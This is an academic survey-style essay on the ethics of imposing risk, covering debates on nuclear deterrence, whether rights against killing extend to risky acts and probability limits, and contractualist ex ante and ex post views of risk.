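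McMahan connects these claims with the principle that one policy is superior to another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely, provided that the increase is not significantly greater than the reduction. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose deterrence has a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war and a 2% chance of ending in Soviet domination, while non-nuclear defence has a 1% chance of war and a 12% chance of domination. Non-nuclear defence cuts the chance of war by nine percentage points and raises the chance of domination by ten, so it is superior by this principle. If deterrence carried only a 1% chance of war, giving it up could reduce that chance by one point at most, and the same ten-point increase in the chance of domination would be far too large. McMahan admitted that his argument would be less likely to succeed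 if deterrence were very safe.

McMahan's claim that disarmament clearly makes nuclear war less likely also depends on his definition of nuclear war, which requires extensive use of nuclear weapons and widespread destruction. If the Soviet Union destroyed one or two American cities to force the rest of the country to surrender, he would count that as a possible cost of Soviet domination instead. This is reasonable as long as the cost is counted somewhere, but disarmament might still make a nuclear attack on an American city more likely.

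McMahan concluded only that a non-nuclear defence was preferable to deterrence as the United States then practised it, not that it was the best policy. A third policy, such as keeping the smallest arsenal that would deter a nuclear attack, might be better than both. Comparing two policies can therefore show that a government should not prefer the one it has, but it cannot show that the other is good enough.

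Kavka had reached the opposite result with his Disaster Avoidance Principle. He held that when people can rank the possible disasters and their probabilities but cannot put reliable numbers on them, it is rational to choose the policy with the smallest chance of any disaster. He believed that nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament, so he favoured deterrence even though nuclear war would be the worse disaster.

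McMahan doubted that belief, but also found a gap in the reasoning. Each policy could lead to either disaster, so a comparison has to include four probabilities. Suppose there is a 3% chance of war under deterrence and a 5% chance of domination after disarmament, as Kavka's ranking requires. If deterrence also carries a 2% chance of domination, and disarmament a 1% chance of war, the totals are 5% and 6%, and deterrence is safer. Raising the chance of domination under deterrence to 4% brings its total to 7%, which makes disarmament safer. For rankings alone to show that deterrence had the smaller chance of disaster, Kavka also had to assume that war after disarmament was at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan thought this doubtful, partly because supporters of deterrence kept warning that small weaknesses in the American arsenal might let the Soviet Union force a surrender.

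Some people defended the gamble by comparing the country to a soldier who would rather risk death than live under a tyrant. McMahan replied that each person may be willing to risk his own life only because he assumes that others will survive. It doesn't follow that people are collectively willing to risk everyone's lives, or that they are entitled to risk the existence of future generations.

### Nuclear ethics in 2023

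In 2023 the political scientist Joseph Nye returned to the subject of his 1986 book *Nuclear Ethics* with *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, the opening essay of a symposium. Future generations were still at the centre of the argument. Nine states had nuclear weapons by then, and Nye thought they were unlikely to agree to abolish them in the short term. Deterrence requires some prospect that a government will use its weapons, but weapons that are too easy to use could lead to a massacre. He concluded that some risk is unavoidable and that the moral task is to work out how best to lower it.

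Nye's approach is also comparative, but it considers fewer options. Lackey and McMahan had compared keeping the deterrent with giving it up, even if the other side kept its own. Nye wanted to make deterrence less dangerous, and he considered intentions, means and consequences in drawing up a ten-point agenda for what he called just deterrence. As Fischhoff and colleagues had warned, the choice of options determines the answer. The safest form of deterrence is the best policy available if disarmament is not a real option. But if disarmament is a real option, showing that one form of deterrence is safer than another does not justify either form.

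Forms of deterrence can differ considerably. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* describes American plans that vary with the opponent. The United States warned North Korea that using nuclear weapons would end its regime. For a war with Russia or China, it planned more limited strikes on military targets, hoping to end the conflict with as little damage as possible. Someone using Nye's approach could compare these plans, though a limited strike that escalates could kill as many people as an unlimited one.

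Rohlfing (2023), in *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence*, called for a new strategy to protect humanity from nuclear catastrophe. She wrote that Nye's framework rests on an obligation to give future generations roughly equal access to important values, including equal chances of survival. That standard compares generations rather than policies. Read literally, it would let a generation that had lived with a high risk of nuclear war leave an equally high risk to its children. Ruling this out requires either a ceiling on the risk or a duty to keep lowering it, which brings back the question of what the alternatives are.

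## Rights against risk and the search for a limit, 1974 to 2024

A ceiling on risk would be easier to defend if it followed from a rule people already accept. Most people think it wrong to kill someone who threatens nobody, and many think no ordinary benefit could excuse it. If a person's right to life also protects her from the danger of death, then a policy that endangers her violates that right, whatever the alternatives were. Philosophers who tried to extend the right this way soon met difficulties.

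### From killing to endangering

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), pictured rights as a boundary around each person that others may not cross without consent. He admitted that actions which only risk crossing the boundary were a serious problem for this view. Mines and railways put passers-by in some danger, perhaps as much as a compulsory game of Russian roulette would if the revolver had enough chambers. A society might still permit the railway and forbid the game because it values only the railway. That judgment considers more than danger, and because a railway's value depends partly on how people would travel without it, the judgment already involves a comparison with the alternatives.

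Nozick considered a probability cutoff that falls as the harm gets worse, so that an action violates someone's rights if the expected harm to him reaches a fixed value. That value could be the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain to happen. But in Nozick's tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is an expected harm of one penny, so hardly any activity would be permitted. Nozick could find no principled way to set the value.

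In "Imposing Risks", an essay in her 1986 collection *Rights, Restitution, and Risk*, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. Critics reply that both can't be true, because turning on the stove is how she caused the death. Perhaps "ought not" refers to what actually happened and "permissible" to what she could have known. Either way, causing the death can violate the neighbour's right to life even if the neighbour had no right to demand that the stove stay off.

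There may still be a separate right against risk. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The chamber turns out to be empty, and the man never finds out. Nobody has harmed him, yet no amount of fun could have justified the game, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and the state could punish the player. Smith takes these as signs that the player infringed a right. But if it is a right against all risk, people infringe it whenever they make toast, since there is a chance, which Smith puts at one in billions, that the toaster will start a fire that kills a neighbour.

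### Forbidding any risk at all

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), put the problem to people who believe in absolute constraints. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose one may shoot him if he is doing it on purpose, but not if he is innocent, however many lives are at stake. Nobody knows which he is. Anyone who accepts the constraint has to say how sure the rescuer must be that the skier is acting on purpose before shooting him.

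If any chance that the skier is innocent rules out shooting, the rescuer may never shoot. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, preferred the example of courts, because many absolutists would allow the shot even if the skier meant no harm. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. If the state may not run even the slightest risk of punishing an innocent person, it can never punish anyone. On the same terms, an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid every act, since there is always some chance that a person once promised not to do it and has forgotten.

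If the constraint instead applied only when the agent was certain of the outcome, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. A man who fired into a crowd, for example, could argue that every bullet might have missed.

Double effect seems to offer a way out. A pilot cannot know that his bombs will miss every civilian, but perhaps he can know that he doesn't intend to kill any. If only intentional killing is absolutely wrong, he can fly and still be sure of obeying the rule. Huemer doubts that people can be so sure of their own intentions. He also imagines a terror bomber who claims that he did not intend to kill innocent people as such, because the enemy would have surrendered just as quickly, and he would have been just as satisfied, if everyone in the city had been a soldier.

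To reject this excuse, one has to say that it is wrong to aim at people one has good reason to think innocent. But how good the reason must be is again a question about probability, so even a ban on policies with wrongful content needs some way of dealing with risk. The doctrine cannot help extend the ban to merely dangerous policies, because nobody who runs such a policy intends the deaths.

The philosopher David McCarthy, whose view Smith reports, held that people have a right against every risk but that rights are not absolute. Someone who suddenly falls ill infringes a stranger's rights if she takes his medicine without permission, but she is justified if it is the only way to save her life. People who make toast likewise infringe their neighbours' rights and are justified in doing so. Smith objects that this makes rights very easy to override, since the only reason to make toast is usually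 a small pleasure. The view also requires comparison, because if every activity infringes someone's rights, one has to weigh the reasons to find out which activities are wrong.

### Forbidding risks above a limit

The obvious compromise is a right against high risks only. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. Smith imagines a player who picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder, aims at someone's head and pulls the trigger. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of killing is 1 in 600,000, which is below the limit, so the right would permit the game. With enough revolvers the game could be safer than making toast, yet people would still want to stop the player and punish him.

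Thomson and McCarthy suggested that the player does wrong because he intends to impose a risk. Smith replies with the case of a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play the game on his neighbour in exchange for a slice of toast from a stranger. He wants only the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill. His act seems wrong because he will risk a life for so little. As with Malone and his revolver, that judgement concerns the risk together with the reason for it.

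Smith proposes distinguishing how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. Roughly, nothing out of the ordinary has to happen for the game to kill someone, because one of the revolvers has a bullet in it, whereas a toaster would have to go wrong in a way that called for an explanation. This is promising for non-comparative judgement because it doesn't need a number. But if the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, that would also have called for an explanation, such as an error in the physics. So would the failure of a dam with a hidden crack, yet the people who live below the dam have a complaint if the chance of such a crack is 1 in 100, however abnormal cracks may be.

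Jackson and Smith, and later Huemer, raised a different objection to limits. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of killing someone innocent, and ten independent acts each carry a 0.5% chance. Each act does enough good to be permissible below the limit, whether or not the agent performs the others. The chance that none of the ten kills anyone is 0.995^10, or about 95.1%. The chance of at least one killing is therefore about 4.9%, almost five times the limit, so the agent may not do all ten even though each is permissible.

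Huemer thinks this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is permissible whether or not one does the other, it should be permissible to do both. A bomb might be safe if someone cuts either the red wire or the blue wire, but explode if she cuts both. The principle doesn't apply to that case, because cutting each wire is permissible only if she leaves the other uncut. The ten risky acts don't interfere with each other in this way.

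Supporters of a limit can avoid some of these cases by applying it to each person separately. If the ten acts endanger ten different people, none of them faces more than a 0.5% chance of death. But this rewards spreading danger across more people, as Britain's HSE had noticed when it set limits for workers. Smith repeats McCarthy's example of a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he pours it into the pond he shares with his neighbour, the neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he pours it into a river, a million people downstream each have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. A limit between those figures would allow him to use the river but not the pond, although using the river gives him nearly two chances in three of harming somebody.

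Huemer gives a more extreme case, in which a soldier in a just war can end it by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent noncombatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million noncombatants. If the limit is a 10% risk for each person, he may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city, because each city has only a 10% chance of being picked. The rule therefore can't consist only of a limit on the risk to each person.

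### Where one policy ends

A natural reply is that the limit should apply to the whole series of acts. If the limit is 1% and each act carries a 0.5% risk, two acts together carry a risk of just under 1%, and a third raises the total to about 1.5%, so the agent may perform only two. Supporters of a limit can accept that the third act is forbidden even though it is otherwise exactly like the first, just as a driver who has had two drinks may have to refuse a third that is no stronger.

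Huemer thinks that this reply fails once the series is long. Suppose that the limit on punishing an innocent person is again 1%, and that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 100,000, which is a stricter standard than any real court meets. If the chance is just below that figure each time, a million convictions will still include about ten innocent people on average, and almost certainly at least one. The criminal law of any large country, judged as a single policy, is therefore far over the limit.

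A limit on the total risk from a series of acts must also specify whose acts count. If everyone's do, a jury may have to acquit a man because other juries have already used up the permitted risk. If only the agent's own acts count, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. In Huemer's example, one jury may convict if it is 95% sure, while another must be 99% sure because it has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent. Nozick had met the same difficulty with many small dangers from different people. No single person causes the total, and banning every act would be needlessly strict when some could go ahead harmlessly.

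People who run dangerous policies also have an interest in what others count as a single policy. A nuclear deterrent with a 0.9% chance of war each year always stays below a yearly limit of 1%, but over thirty years the chance of war is about 24%. A company could divide one hazardous project among ten subsidiaries so that each stayed within the limit. The people in charge should not be able to make a policy acceptable by dividing it up on paper. A sensible rule would count everything they plan or can foresee doing as one undertaking, though this won't settle every case.

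Such a rule would still condemn the courts, since a state can foresee millions of trials. But Huemer's example depends on adding up separate wrongs to different people. Most people who run a criminal court accept that it will sometimes punish an innocent person and still think it worth having, but they don't have to say the same of a policy that might kill everyone. A limit can apply to the total chance of a worldwide catastrophe without applying to the total chance that a court will ever make a mistake. Judging whole policies is then much less absurd, because few activities noticeably increase the chance of such a catastrophe.

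### One death or a billion

A limit on probability alone ignores how many people would die. Barrington (2023), who argues in *Absolutist AI* for building absolute prohibitions into AI systems, raises this objection to what he calls discounting views, which treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. If a 0.1% chance counts as zero, a 0.1% chance of killing one person counts the same as a 0.1% chance of killing a billion. But anyone forced to choose between these risks should obviously choose the risk to one person.

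Barrington's earlier thesis, *Deontological decision theory* (2022), gave another example, in which two commanders want to test a missile and any possibility with a probability below 0.3% counts as zero. Boris has a 0.4% chance of hitting a building with 100 civilians in it, so he may not fire. Doris also has a 0.4% chance of an accident, but her missile would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people in it and the other with 101. The probability of hitting each building is 0.2%, so she may ignore both possibilities and fire. It is absurd that Doris may fire and Boris may not, just because there are two buildings she might hit.

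These are good objections to ignoring small probabilities, but they are weaker against a ceiling. Someone who sets a ceiling can apply it to the total chance of killing anyone, in which case neither commander may fire. The ceiling can also be lower for larger disasters, as Nozick suggested. Nor does a ceiling require anyone to treat the risk below it as zero. HSE, for example, expects employers to keep reducing that risk. Barrington's examples do rule out a single figure that applies however many people are in danger.

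Barrington proposes rounding the expected number of wrongful killings instead of the probability. If we round to the nearest hundredth, a 0.1% chance of killing one person is an expected 0.001 killings, which rounds to zero, so an ordinary benefit can justify it. A 0.1% chance of killing a billion people is an expected million killings, which no ordinary benefit can justify. With eight billion people alive, a chance of killing everyone would round to zero only if it were below about 1 in 1.6 trillion, and nobody can show that an unfamiliar technology is that safe. Barrington lets the rounding unit depend on the context, so he could choose a larger one, but he would then have to justify its size.

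Barrington also accepts an odd consequence of allowing even a small risk of something that is absolutely wrong. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber. One of its hundred chambers is loaded, and he may run a 1% risk of killing her for a good enough reason. If the loaded chamber is in place, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but save a great many other people. Otherwise, it will only frighten her. Ronnie should pull the trigger, because the chance of saving so many people justifies the risk. Yet if he could look inside the gun, he should not pull the trigger whatever he saw, because he would then be certain either to kill her or to frighten her for nothing. Barrington thinks an absolutist can accept this, but it means that Ronnie is permitted to pull the trigger only because he doesn't know whether the loaded chamber is in place.

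### Discounting the wrong by its probability

Huemer's preferred solution is to give every wrong a finite weight. If a certain killing has weight *W*, a killing with probability *p* has weight *p* × *W*. Suppose that one may kill an innocent person only if this saves at least 1,000 others. An act with a 0.5% risk of killing someone is then permissible only if it saves at least five people. Ten such acts must save at least fifty people in total, which is also the number required to justify their combined risk. Adding one more permissible act therefore never makes the whole series wrong, and the paradox disappears.

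This is still a constraint, because it forbids killing one person to save two, or even 999. But it can be overridden, and like proportionality in war, it requires comparing the act with the alternatives. If someone else is about to rescue the five people, or if a safer act would also save them, saving them no longer justifies the 0.5% risk.

The game with 100,000 revolvers is the hardest case for this solution. By the same figures, justifying its 1 in 600,000 chance of killing someone requires a benefit worth 1/600 of a life. If the game were broadcast, a hundred million viewers might together get that much pleasure from it, but few people would think this made the game permissible. Huemer could add that some pleasures provide no reason at all to endanger someone, but that would mean the size of a benefit is not the only thing that matters.

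Lazar and Lee-Stronach, in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), argue that absolutists can handle risk with ordinary expected utility theory. According to Barrington's thesis, they put an upper bound on the total value of lesser goods. Suppose that curing any number of headaches is worth at most a hundredth as much as avoiding one killing. Curing enough headaches can then justify a risk of killing below 1%, but no number of cures can justify a higher risk. The 1% limit follows from the values, without a separate rule.

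On these figures, ten acts that each carry a 0.5% risk of killing someone could not all be justified by curing headaches. Together the acts weigh 5% as much as a killing, and all the headaches in the world weigh at most 1% as much. Once the early acts have cured a great many headaches, curing more adds almost nothing, so whether a later act is worth its risk depends on the earlier ones. This doesn't violate Huemer's principle, which applies only to acts that are permissible whether or not one performs the others. The bound would have to cover the viewers' pleasure and a company's profits as well as headaches, and someone would have to set it. Even then, it would rule out only lesser goods as a justification, and wouldn't show that a dangerous policy is wrong if its purpose is to save lives.

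### What riskier killings add

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, asks whether the size of a risk still matters once someone has died. Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, the building has been silent and she thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is in it. In another, she hears a voice that might be a television and thinks the chance is 80%. Lazar argues that the second killing is itself a worse wrong, whereas many philosophers would say that Allie is more to blame in the second version but wrongs Bruce equally in both.

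Lazar gives two reasons, respect and security. By going ahead at 80%, Allie shows that she values an innocent life at no more than 1.25 times the commercial benefit. At 1%, she could value it at up to a hundred times the benefit and still go ahead. Going ahead at 80% therefore shows much greater disrespect for Bruce. It also makes him less secure, because it shows that she would have gone ahead at any lower probability, so he could have escaped only by luck. He thinks it is bad for people to depend on luck in this way, even if they never find out.

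If Lazar is right, the danger of an act counts against it directly, not merely as a sign of bad character. Danger also comes in degrees, so nobody has to find the exact probability at which it begins to count. But his measure of disrespect already compares the risk with what Allie stood to gain. In a later version of the story, the building will fall on a school and kill scores of children unless she demolishes it at once. Lazar thinks she still disrespects Bruce, although she is justified. That is doubtful by his own measure, because imposing an 80% risk on Bruce to save scores of children does not suggest that she values his life too little.

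The argument from security depends less on what Allie gains, but it also has a limit. Lazar says that if the building is empty, and nobody had any prospect of being inside, Allie wrongs no one even if she thought there was an 80% chance that someone was there, though she is still to blame. By the same reasoning, if it was physically impossible for the air to ignite, the people who ran the Trinity test wronged nobody by taking that chance, whatever they believed. Condemning a policy before its outcome is known requires a standard that applies to what the agent had reason to believe at the time.

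### A blurred limit can still be exceeded

None of these philosophers found a number that follows from the ban on killing. That doesn't show that there is no limit and that people must always compare a dangerous policy with its alternatives. Any exact speed at which driving through a housing estate becomes reckless would be somewhat arbitrary, but 150 miles an hour, a speed that Lazar mentions, is certainly too fast. Similarly, if reasonable people disagree about whether the limit on the chance of killing everyone is one in a thousand or one in a million, they can still agree that one in ten exceeds it.

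The paradox of accumulating risks doesn't show that comparison is needed either. It shows that a limit has to apply to a course of conduct as well as to single acts, and that people will disagree about where the course of conduct ends. That disagreement doesn't matter when a single act is clearly over the limit, and a policy can be clearly over the limit even if nobody knows exactly where the limit is. These arguments do count against deriving an absolute limit from an absolute ban on killing, and they make it hard to judge policies near the limit.

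A better argument for comparison is that clear cases may be clear only because the alternatives are so obvious. The driver on the housing estate can slow down. To test whether the danger alone makes his speeding wrong, we have to keep his speed the same and make slowing down worse. Suppose he is driving a bomb out of the estate, and it will kill everyone who lives there unless he gets it out soon. Most people would then want him to drive very fast. A policy with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is harder to test this way, because few alternatives are as bad. This explains why such a policy seems wrong whatever the alternatives, but it doesn't show that the policy would be wrong if one of them were worse.

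### When every option exceeds the limit

Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of killing someone and a driver's brakes have failed. If he steers left, he has a 10% chance of killing a pedestrian, and if he steers right or does nothing, he has a 30% chance. Every option exceeds the limit, but he should still steer left. It would be perverse to tell him that his choice makes no difference because every option is forbidden.

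A supporter of the limit can agree and still call steering left wrong. Lazar says that someone who is going to act impermissibly ought at least to choose the least wrongful option available. On this view, we can condemn each option without comparing it with the others, and we need the comparison only to choose between them. This makes sense if the driver knew that his brakes were bad, though his wrongful act was setting out when he could have stayed at home and been well within the limit. If the brakes failed without warning, he did nothing wrong by steering left, and the limit is no longer a test of what he may do.

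Barrington shows that telling people to take the smallest risk then isn't enough. Suppose steering right had a 10% risk, while steering left had a 10.0001% risk but would also cure billions of headaches. Someone who discounts only small probabilities must tell the driver to steer right, however great the benefit of steering left. With Barrington's rounding, the two risks will almost always come out the same, so the driver can steer left to cure the headaches. His method needs no special rule for such emergencies because it compares the options from the start. An agent chooses the option with the fewest expected killings after rounding and uses other benefits to break ties.

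Anscombe and McMahan would point out that most people who run terrible risks are not in the driver's position. A government can usually do nothing, and doing nothing doesn't kill anyone. If the limit applies only to risks that a government creates, there will almost always be an option that stays within it. To condemn a policy that exceeds the limit, one then needs only to check that there is a tolerable way to avoid the policy, without ranking the alternatives or deciding which is best. Consequentialists demand much more than this, but the check is still a comparison if the alternative has to be tolerable as well as permissible.

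An invented case shows why a limit on risk has to take the alternatives into account. An asteroid has a 30% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. A government can try to deflect it with a nuclear explosion, which would remove that danger but carry a 10% chance of breaking the asteroid into pieces that would kill everyone instead. An absolute limit of 1% on the danger a government may create would forbid the attempt, leaving everyone three times as likely to die. The limit was meant to protect those people, and it is hard to think of a reason for keeping to it that any of them ought to accept.

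## Justifying a risk to each person exposed to it, 1998 to the present

A fixed limit gave the wrong answer about the asteroid because nobody could have explained to the people the limit protected why they should accept a 30% chance of death instead of 10%. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon made this kind of explanation the test of right and wrong. He argued that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. His theory is called contractualism because it derives moral duties from principles that people could agree on.

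Under Scanlon's contractualism, people may reject a principle only because of what it would do to them personally, and they can't add their objections together. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) repeats Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering extremely painful electric shocks after an accident in a television transmitter room. His rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. A utilitarian would leave him there if enough viewers would be disappointed. Scanlon would free him, because the interruption would harm no single viewer nearly as much as the shocks are harming Jones.

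Contractualists still have to compare a policy with its alternatives. If the rescuers could free Jones only by electrocuting a technician, the technician would have a stronger complaint than Jones. Scanlon held that you cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, calls this the Greater Burden Principle. To apply it, one finds the strongest complaint anyone has against each possible principle and chooses the principle whose strongest complaint is weakest. In the asteroid case, each person has a stronger complaint against banning the deflection than against attempting it.

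### Prospects or outcomes

A person's complaint against a risky policy could depend on her prospects before anyone acts, or on what eventually happens to her. Philosophers call these the ex ante and ex post views. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, separated them with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless a government makes one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one permanently paralysed leg. The second has no side effects but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing for each child, so about 1,000 children will die.

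If we judge the vaccines by each child's prospects, the worst complaint against the second is a 0.1% chance of death. Most people would prefer that risk to the certainty of a paralysed leg, so this view supports the second vaccine. But if we judge by outcomes, the worst complaint is that of a child who dies, which outweighs any complaint about a paralysed leg, so this view supports the first.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon judged a risk by its outcomes. This makes it hard to allow air travel or bridge building, since somebody will almost certainly die and no one who benefits gains as much as that person loses. Scanlon answered that a principle could permit such projects if those in charge took a certain level of care, because those who benefit could object to a stricter rule. But if benefits to different people may not be added together, it is unclear how any one person's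 objection could be strong enough. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon accepted that one should sometimes judge a risk by people's prospects. Rüger notes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) that Scanlon credited an earlier version of Frick's article for the change.

Frick's main argument begins with what is best for a single child. Rüger illustrates it by giving a life in full health a value of 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine is worth 8 to a child called Ann, and the second is worth 9.99. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and every other child's guardian would do the same. A government that chose the second could tell each child, including those who later died, that it had done what was best for her given what anyone knew at the time.

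Sophia Reibetanz Moreau had already found a difficulty with this approach in 1998. In her example, which Suikkanen retells, a hundred labourers are about to till a field containing an unexploded mine, which will seriously injure one of them. You can remove it, but you will catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer has only a 1% chance of being injured, so his complaint is a tenth as strong as yours, and the approach permits you to leave the mine there. Yet you know that one of them will be injured, and not knowing which one seems a poor reason to care less about him.

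Rüger makes a similar point with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes. He will either kill the one in the weakest box or slightly disfigure the other 25, leaving each of them with a life worth 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, a contractualist will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 if the villain kills and 9.52 if he disfigures, so anyone judging by prospects must let him kill. With only twenty hostages, disfigurement would give each of them better prospects. Rüger objects that judging by prospects lets the number of people who would suffer a minor harm decide whether someone dies, which is what contractualists wanted to prevent.

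Another objection concerns a rule under which researchers pick a few people at random and perform dangerous medical experiments on them against their will. The discoveries might improve everyone's prospects, so nobody could reject the rule in advance. Frick replies that a policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage, and that nobody could justify the experiment to the people selected for it. This is a good reply, and it also applies to nuclear deterrence. Even if a sincere threat improved everyone's prospects, a policy that included carrying it out would fail Frick's test, because nobody could justify the launch to the civilians it was about to kill.

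Aaron James argued in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) that contractualists face a dilemma. If they judge by outcomes, they will struggle to justify the risks of most public policy, but if they judge by prospects, they may end up with something close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He recommended judging by prospects. Suikkanen instead lets people object both to what happened to them and to the risk they lived under. Someone who dies playing Russian roulette then has two complaints, and a survivor still has one even though he was never hurt.

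### Who gets the benefit

Much depends on who benefits. In an invented case, a mosquito-borne fever gives each person on an island's coast a 5% chance of dying. Spraying insecticide would cut this to 3% but add a 1% chance of dying of poisoning. Each person's total risk would fall from 5% to about 4%, so everyone's prospects would improve. But if the government knew of an equally effective spray with a poisoning risk of only 0.1%, each person could reject a principle that allowed the more poisonous one. The same reasoning would count against building plant A if plant C were available.

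Now suppose the wind carries all the poison into the hills, where nobody catches the fever. A thousand people in the hills would each face a 1% risk and gain nothing, while a thousand people on the coast would each gain two percentage points. If only the size of the risk counts, a coast dweller's complaint against a ban on spraying is twice as strong as a hill dweller's complaint against the spraying, even though one might expect contractualists to protect the people in the hills. A contractualist can avoid this result by holding that being poisoned by the government is worse than dying of a fever the government failed to prevent. Lackey used this distinction between killing and failing to save against nuclear deterrence. Scanlon leaves room for it, since he allows people to object on grounds other than lost welfare, such as having no control over their own bodies.

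The ban on adding up complaints makes a difference when many people each gain a little. If spraying cuts the risk to each of 10,000 people on the coast by only half a percentage point, it will save about fifty of them and kill about ten people in the hills. A utilitarian will spray, but someone who judges by prospects will not, because the 1% risk to each person in the hills is larger than the reduction for each person on the coast. Someone who judges by outcomes will also spray, since someone will almost certainly die either way and Scanlon allows numbers to break ties between equally strong complaints.

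Frick's view faces this problem when a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident for a hundred others from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save about two lives, but Frick would rescue the trapped man, whose complaint is much stronger than any other miner's. If there were a thousand other miners, the safety work would save about twenty lives, and his view would still favor the rescue. Frick concedes that this goes too far and that other moral principles should supplement his view. Rüger objects that a theory is not worth much if it can be supplemented with rival principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. That is too harsh, because a theory can correctly describe one kind of reason without describing them all, but Frick still needs to say when other reasons outweigh the kind he describes.

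### When everyone would die together

Suppose that the islanders' risks of poisoning are not independent, and that the spray has a 1% chance of killing everyone but is otherwise safe. Each coast dweller still accepts a 1% chance of being poisoned in return for a two-point cut in her risk from fever. If only her own chance of survival counts, she has no more reason to object than before. Yet the original policy would certainly poison some people, whereas this one would probably poison nobody but might kill everyone on the island.

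Steuwer shows that contractualists find it hard to count this difference against the policy, whether they judge by prospects or by outcomes. In one of his cases, the American government has to contain a pathogen carried by a comet and has two ways to do it. With the first, Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, will lose his leg. The second releases a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians and otherwise won't affect them. On average the gas kills one person, so a utilitarian would probably sacrifice the leg. But each Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, a risk that people often take when they cross a road. Judging by outcomes doesn't strengthen the Californians' complaint, because even the worst-off of them will probably be fine. Bob Johnson's complaint is therefore stronger, and the government may release the gas. HSE's limits on individual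 risk had the same weakness.

Contractualists can strengthen the complaint without adding up lives. A mother who accepts a small chance of dying usually assumes that her children will survive her. If they would die with her, along with everyone who might have continued her work, she loses much more, and her objection is still personal. How much this adds varies from person to person, but it is unlikely to make her complaint billions of times stronger, so the contractualist does not reach the same answer as someone who counts every death.

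A government that poisons ten people can support their families, but if it poisoned everyone, there would also be nobody left to compensate. Many people think that compensating victims or their families is part of what makes dangerous but useful activities acceptable. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer argues that contractualists who judge by prospects cannot explain why victims are owed this. If he is right, their view leaves out something that makes ordinary risks easier to justify. A policy that could poison everyone has to be justified before the spraying starts, without relying on compensation for that outcome.

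A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent later generations from existing. People who will live whatever we do can object if we leave them poisoned land, but people whose existence we prevent are harder to include, since a complaint seems to need someone to make it. Zameska (2025) argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that contractualists owe justification only to actual people. Suppose you must either fire a revolver at someone, with one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Both choices carry the same chance of killing one person, but Zameska would destroy the box, because the person in front of the gun certainly exists, while the box may contain nobody to whom you owe a justification.

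The argument is doubtful in the case of the box, because anyone inside is as real as the person in front of the gun and has as much to lose. It is more plausible for people whom a catastrophe would prevent from ever living, because no one then loses a life. A contractualist can still agree with McMahan that future generations should exist, without treating this as a complaint those generations have. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to each other, which leaves room for other reasons to care whether humanity continues. Those reasons would have to be weighed against complaints, and his theory doesn't supply a method for doing so.

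### A fair exchange of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right rather than a comparison of complaints. Knutsson (2025) reports in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* that Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. Hansson calls the question of when they override it the "exemption problem". His solution is that others may expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

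Nozick and Thomson had trouble with rights against risk because nearly everything people do endangers somebody. Hansson's condition allows most of these activities. A cyclist is in some danger from delivery vans, but she also receives deliveries, and the van drivers have to put up with cyclists. The condition is met if she gains from the arrangement as a whole and others do not benefit at her expense, even if a particular van does nothing for her.

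The island's hill dwellers can use this condition to object to the spraying. Even if the coast gains more than they lose, the government would have to show that the islanders regularly accept risks for each other and that the hill dwellers gain from the whole exchange. For instance, people on the coast might live with the danger of explosions from a fuel depot that supplies the hills. This condition is less strict than requiring every policy to benefit everyone it endangers, but it rules out repeatedly using the same people for the sake of others.

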